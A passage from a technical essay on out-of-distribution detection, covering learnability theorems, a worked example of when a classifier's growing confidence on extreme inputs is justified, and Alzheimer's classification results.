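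Strictly speaking, digital images meet this condition because there are finitely many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. Finiteness helps because a learner can, in principle, accept exactly the inputs it has already seen and wait until it has seen nearly all the familiar ones, but a guarantee of that kind has no practical value.

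Fang and colleagues also prove that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds if familiar and foreign inputs are always more than some distance τ apart and all inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. They think near-OOD detection may be unlearnable because the familiar and foreign inputs may overlap, and they conclude that no one should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility theorems to AUROC, so postponing the choice of a threshold does not avoid them.

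In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a counterexample to a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, that detection is learnable whenever some available rule is perfect and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning. Each rule in the counterexample accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all out-of-distribution inputs equal that one number, a learner cannot tell from the training examples which number it is.

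The improvement comes from a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the problem. Under this definition, detection with a gap of τ is learnable even when inputs are unbounded. The learner accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known diameter, detection is learnable under the original definition too.

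Near-OOD detection also becomes learnable if the in-distribution and OOD densities do not overlap and one of them is Hölder continuous, which limits how abruptly it can change. A smooth OOD density that is zero on the in-distribution region must stay low just outside it, so small balls around the training examples contain few OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current detectors may work because real data have such properties.

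Detection is still hard in practice. Covering every possible CIFAR-10 image with balls of radius 5 would take more than 10^1300 balls. Real photographs occupy a much smaller set, but nobody knows how many examples would cover it. The theorems also assume training without foreign examples. Outlier Exposure and lists of foreign names supply information that the theorems exclude, so they can succeed where familiar data alone would not, as long as the examples resemble the inputs the system later receives.

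### When certainty is the right answer

Detecting that an input is extreme does not determine how confident a classifier should be about it. When a genuine extreme value makes the diagnosis obvious, as in the previous section's laboratory example, a classifier that falls back to assigning equal probability to every class discards the clearest evidence in the record.

Suppose a measurement x is normally distributed in two equally large groups, with a mean of 0 in healthy people, a mean of 2 in sick people, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The log-odds of sickness are then exactly 2x − 2. A ReLU network that continues this line beyond its training data gives the correct log-odds at every distance, so its growing certainty is also correct.

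However, the answer is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The last column of the table shows the probability of sickness if the standard deviation among healthy people is 1.1 instead of 1.

| x | Equal spread | Healthy spread of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
| 22 | 1.000 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.000000002 |

At x = 30, the two models are practically certain of opposite diagnoses. With 100 people per group, the standard error of an estimated spread is about 0.07, so a spread of 1 is hard to distinguish from 1.1. Someone who found both models equally credible should average their predictions, which gives a probability of 0.5. This is reasonable because the data don't determine which diagnosis is right, even though the truth may not be uncertain at all.

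Extreme values can also be errors. If one record in 10,000 contains a mistake that produces such a value, and one patient in a million truly has it, 99% of the extreme records are mistakes. A doctor should check these records before anyone trusts a diagnosis based on them. This argument does not apply to dates, which are rarely wrong and always increase over time.

The Alzheimer's results are mixed on whether an even split across the three classes would be better than a network's own predictions. In the years 2016 to 2022, the network given only the scan and date had a log loss of 1.51, which is worse than the 1.10 of an even split. The network with the patient's history had a log loss of 0.74, which is better than an even split. Some of its advantage may come from the mix of cases. Its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three classes, was 27%, and a classifier would get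 the same score by always predicting one class that made up 68% of the cases.

An even split also depends on how the developer defines the classes. If they are normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's, Alzheimer's gets a probability of one third. If the developer divides Alzheimer's into an early and a late stage, the two stages together get one half for the same patient. The class frequencies in the training data would be a less arbitrary fallback, but they too can be wrong for the patients who produce extreme values.

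If a measurement is known to affect the outcome in only one direction, a developer can cap the input at the highest value in the training data. If that value is 5 in the example, every larger x gets a probability of at least 0.997 under both models, and the reversal at x = 22 never occurs. The confidence stays below 1, as aim (a) requires, without falling to an even split. But a value that exceeds the cap because it was recorded in the wrong unit would get the same probability, so the system still has to flag the original reading for someone to check.
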